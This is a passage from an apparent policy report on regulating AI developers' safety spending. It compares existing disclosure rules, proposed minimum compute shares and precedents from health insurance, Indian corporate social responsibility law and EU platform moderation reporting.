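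### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that AI has no settled list of safety measures. Regulators define the phases of a drug trial, and engineers agree on what a scrubber does. The census survey could therefore ask factories about particular kinds of equipment, though machines that served two purposes were still a problem. AI developers disagree about whether training a model to follow instructions is safety work at all, and much of their safety research is more like the efficient boiler than the chimney filter. A similar survey of AI developers would first need an agreed list, and someone would have to revise it often as methods changed.

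AI safety also has no unit of output. Economists can divide drug spending by the number of approved drugs. Monitors in power plant chimneys measured sulphur dioxide emissions, so economists could calculate the cost per ton removed. Nobody can measure how much risk a safety project removed, so a look-back can compare planned and actual spending but can't show whether the price of safety rose or fell. The model safety cost statement described earlier has the same limit, since it lists only what a developer put in.

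There are too few leading AI developers for some of the methods used to study drug and pollution-control costs. Morgenstern and his co-authors needed data from many plants to account for the differences between them, and the Tufts centre could publish an average across ten companies without revealing any one company's figures. With three or four leading AI companies, an average would conceal very little, and one unusual company could determine the result. Researchers would have to study each developer separately, which makes access to its internal records more important than it was for drugs or pollution.

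There is also less time to check AI developers' claims. The 2016 Tufts study covered drugs first tested on people between 1995 and 2007, and the delay mattered little because trials changed slowly. By the time a similar study of today's AI models appeared, developers would have replaced both the models and the safety methods many times. Checking a claim is useful within about a year, while the staff who made the decision are still there and the company still has the job logs.

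## Required disclosure and minimum spending rules

No law in the United States or the European Union sets how much an AI developer must spend on safety or requires it to publish what it spends. Several rules mention resources in general terms, but a developer could follow all of them without producing a figure that outsiders could check.

### What the rules require today

The EU goes furthest, with an AI Act that makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on the scale of a whole society. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a signatory's management must ensure that the people responsible for these risks have appropriate "human resources", "financial resources" and "computational resources". An appendix also calls for adequate chips and staff for the teams testing the models. The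 code gives no figure for what counts as adequate, and the drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these duties.

The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is optional and that a developer may prove compliance in another way. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. A 3 percent fine on $33 billion, roughly Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, would be about $1 billion. The Commission could therefore ask a company for its safety budget and punish a refusal, but the public might never see the answer.

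California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Large developers must publish a framework that includes their "internal governance practices", but the law has no provision on budgets, staff or chips. It forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer spoke reasonably and in good faith. A company that made up the share of its compute it uses for safety might break this rule, although a court would first have to decide that the figure describes how the company manages risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

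New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, and its final version closely resembles California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the attorney general will share enforcement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it might be able, without a new law, to require developers to report a figure for safety resources.

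The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 made two promises that nobody can enforce. They said they would assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to managing the risks of their models, and that they would be open about how they were doing this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The newest agreement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company must "implement robust internal controls", "empower an internal team" to check them, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord sets no amount of compute,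 money or staff for safety research. Its auditors would judge whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass without doing any alignment research.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism in it. The text leaves room for a later law, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

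| Rule | Words on resources | Who can enforce it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Appropriate staff, money and compute | European Commission, through the AI Act | 3 percent of revenue or €15 million |
| SB 53 | None | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | None | New York's attorney general and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
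| Seoul commitments | "sufficient resources" | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | None | Nobody | None |

### Proposals for a minimum

Researchers and one company head have proposed going further. To work as a rule, a proposal needs a total from which to calculate the required amount, a definition of safety work, someone to check compliance, and a penalty for violations.

| Proposal | Base | What counts | Who checks | Sanction |
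|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and others, 2024: at least a third | AI research budgets | Safety and ethical use | Nobody named | None |
| AI Futures Project, 2026: 25 percent, with 70 percent for customers | All of a company's compute | Published safety work, or compute donated to safety nonprofits | Outside auditors | Left open |
| Amodei, 2026: slow the whole industry | None, because it limits pace | No spending category | Outside monitors | None for low spending |
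| Tax on AI chips, raised by Jones, 2025 | Chip sales | Whatever the fund pays for | Tax authority | Ordinary tax penalties |

Bengio and his co-authors appeal to companies and public funders, and their proposal would need much more detail to become a law. A company could meet it by working on fairness or privacy while doing nothing about loss of control.

The AI Futures Project gives the most detail. Its example allocation leaves 5 percent of a company's compute for capability research, but it assumes that safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent would, making the effective share 10 percent. To stop companies from evading the minimum share for customers, it would ban them from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise a company could sell compute to a friendly firm, which would use it to produce training data and sell the data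 back.

These shares would almost completely change how a company like Anthropic uses its compute. Anthropic's accounts imply that paying customers got at most 27 percent of its compute in the first half of 2026. The 70 percent customer minimum would probably count free users too, but the gap is still likely to be large. Safety got about 4 percent of all compute, by the earlier estimate from Anthropic's 6 percent figure, so a 25 percent minimum would multiply it by about six. The AI Futures Project intends the full shares to apply once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Before then, it recommends starting at about 5 percent, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research.

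Amodei proposes slowing frontier AI development. As Gan summarises it, companies would use the extra time for safety research, but a company could obey the slowdown and use its spare chips for anything else. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let a court block a dangerous model, but not merely because its developer spent little on safety.

Jones raised the chip tax as a question on the last page of his paper on AI risk spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion. If the tax rate had been 1 percent and suppliers had passed all of it on, Anthropic's share would have been $188 million, almost a quarter of what it probably spent on safety compute in that time. A tax inspector would need only invoices. The fund that gave out the money would judge what each job was for, and it would have no reason to exaggerate. But outside researchers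 often can't study the newest models, and a company that had paid the tax might cut its own safety team.

### Health insurers, Indian companies and social networks

Lawmakers have set minimum spending shares in other industries. Since 2011, US health insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and on improving its quality, or 85 percent for plans sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short pays its customers the difference. Insurers paid back about $1.1 billion in 2012 and $2.5 billion in 2020, so the sanction has some force. The calculation averages three years, which makes it hard for an insurer to benefit from one good year, and it exempts the smallest insurers, whose costs vary too much for the ratio to be reliable.

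The arguments have mostly been over what counts as improving quality. Some insurers included overhead such as marketing and office costs, until federal regulators clarified in 2022 that only spending directly related to quality qualified. From 2018, regulators let insurers claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums for quality work without documenting it, until a federal court struck the option down in 2021. The flat rate saved paperwork but gave insurers credit for work they might not have done. Insurance agents also lobbied regulators, without success, to leave their commissions out of the calculation.

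The economists Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone found that insurers below the minimum reached it by paying out more in medical claims. Their spending on claims rose by 7 percent in the market for individual plans and 2 percent in the market for group plans, but premiums did not fall. This was disappointing because the law was supposed to make insurance cheaper. A safety minimum is supposed to raise spending, so the same response would count as success if the extra money bought useful research.

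Since 2014, India has required companies above a certain size to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes from an official list. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021, it has had to pay the unspent money into a public fund, or into a separate account if a project is still under way, and it faces a fine if it doesn't.

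Two features of India's rule would cause trouble if lawmakers copied them for AI. A developer that is losing money would owe nothing, however much it spent on training. The rule also excludes work that a company does in the normal course of business. This stops companies from relabelling ordinary work to meet the requirement, but safety research is part of an AI developer's normal business, so the exclusion would rule out most of the work the law was meant to encourage.

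The law and economics scholars Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found that after the law took effect, Indian companies that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their spending, while large companies that had been spending more than 2 percent reduced it. A developer already giving safety 12 percent of its compute might likewise treat a legal minimum of 10 percent as a target and drift down to it, and its managers could justify the cut by pointing to the law.

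The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year how many people they assign to content moderation for each official language, but it sets no minimum. In the first round, in late 2023, X reported 2,294 moderators and TikTok 6,125. X's next report showed almost 20 percent fewer moderators, covering seven EU languages instead of 11. In May 2024 the European Commission cited the cut when it ordered X to hand over more information about its moderation.

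Comparing companies was less useful than comparing two reports from the same company, because platforms counted moderators differently. The Commission later imposed a common template, and the first reports to use it came out in early 2026. An AI disclosure law would save about two years by starting with a common template.

### The case for a minimum, and how a lab would meet it

The best argument for a minimum is that competition discourages voluntary spending. A developer that moves chips to safety research on its own may fall behind rivals that don't, so even managers who want to spend more may hold back. A law that binds every large developer removes that reason to hold back. It also defines what developers must spend, whereas OpenAI was free to decide what its own 20 percent pledge had meant.

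A minimum is also easy to apply evenly, because the required share of compute is the same for every company, and bribery is easier to spot when the rule is clear. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and keep it below a ceiling, perhaps around 1 percent a month. But an assessor's judgement is hard to prove wrong, so a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked, and companies could press assessors for a lower estimate.

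A lab could meet a minimum spending rule by relabeling work instead of doing more safety research. The imaginary lab from the model safety cost statement used 20 million chip-hours in a quarter, 1.6 million of them on safety and 0.9 million on mixed work. Under a 10 percent minimum, it needs 2 million safety hours and is 0.4 million short. It could do the extra research, which would cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million at the prices used earlier. It could also move 0.4 million hours of mixed work into the safety category, which would cost nothing. If the law's base covers only research, the lab could instead reclassify 4 million hours of other research as product development, and its 1.6 million safety hours would be 10 percent of the remaining 16 million.

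An auditor's random sample would almost certainly include some of the relabelled hours, since they make up a fifth of the total. The lab would answer that the work does make its models safer, and it might be right. Only a legal definition could settle the dispute, and American regulators took more than a decade to decide what insurers could count.

Lawmakers could refuse to count any work that also speeds up capability research. That closes the gap, but it also discourages labs from choosing safety methods that improve their products, which are the methods companies are most likely to use. The AI Futures Project mainly proposes counting only published work. Alternatively, it suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain from the capability insights in its safety research, and that the regulator adjust the minimum accordingly. Such estimates would be hard to make and easy to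 dispute. This problem affects the whole rule's design, because Gan finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside unless the work also advances capability.

Spending is also a poor measure of results. A lab could meet the minimum with badly designed experiments, whereas customers can at least recognise what insurers buy. According to the AI Futures Project, spending a constant share is a poor way to distribute the effort over time, because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with the research.

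The easiest objection to answer is that a spending minimum would burden small companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already exempt them from the main duties by setting a revenue threshold, and a spending minimum could do the same. But a revenue threshold would also exempt a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product. A threshold based on compute would cover that laboratory.

The penalty would also have to grow with the shortfall. In the first half of 2026, one percentage point of the compute that Anthropic did not use for paying customers cost about $65 million. A company that stayed one point below a minimum would save that much but risk a fine of only $1 million under a law like SB 53. Under a rule modeled on the insurance rebate, the company would pay the full shortfall to an independent research fund, so it could not save money by falling short.

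### Disclosure alone

A disclosure law would be easier to write than a minimum spending rule and harder to game. A company that only has to publish its safety share would still want the number to look good, but it would have no minimum to reach by slightly changing what it labels as safety. Lawmakers also need the data before they can choose a sensible minimum. The only share that a leading developer has published covers one week at Anthropic, so a 10 percent minimum written into a bill today would be a guess.

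The law could require a method note like the one described earlier and punish false statements in it. Confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold the spending shares, since an auditor can confirm the total privately.

Companies have a stronger reason to withhold the records behind the shares than the shares themselves. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at METR, describes what happened when METR negotiated with companies for information about risk. METR had to justify each question in advance, lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to redact. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss what they had learned. A disclosure law without a right of access would probably leave auditors in the same position.

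The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the US and China calls for AI companies to disclose almost everything. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo says companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then read the safety projects, and relabelling other work as safety would be pointless. But this would eliminate most of the companies' trade secrets and give their research to foreign rivals. For these reasons, the METR researcher would welcome such openness but expects a more limited system built on outside auditors.

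Disclosure rules alone let a company publish a low figure and carry on. X's staffing report had consequences because the Commission could also fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking other duties in the same law. An AI developer that reported giving 1 percent of its compute to safety would not break any rule in California or New York.

Fist and colleagues propose a middle course. Congress would require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated AI research, and experts would set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds. Companies would need to be given incentives to move compute and staff to safety work, or to serving customers, only after crossing a threshold. This avoids imposing a burden that may prove unnecessary. Fist and colleagues also propose that a policy should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage, a test that a plain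 minimum might pass too. Waiting for a threshold to be crossed could delay action too long. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones.

Lawmakers could reduce that risk by pairing disclosure with a small minimum from the start, such as the AI Futures Project's 5 percent. That minimum would hardly change how Anthropic allocates its compute if the estimate of about 4 percent is right, but it would change how much of its safety work the company has to publish. It would also show whether Anthropic's competitors are below 5 percent and, if so, by how much.
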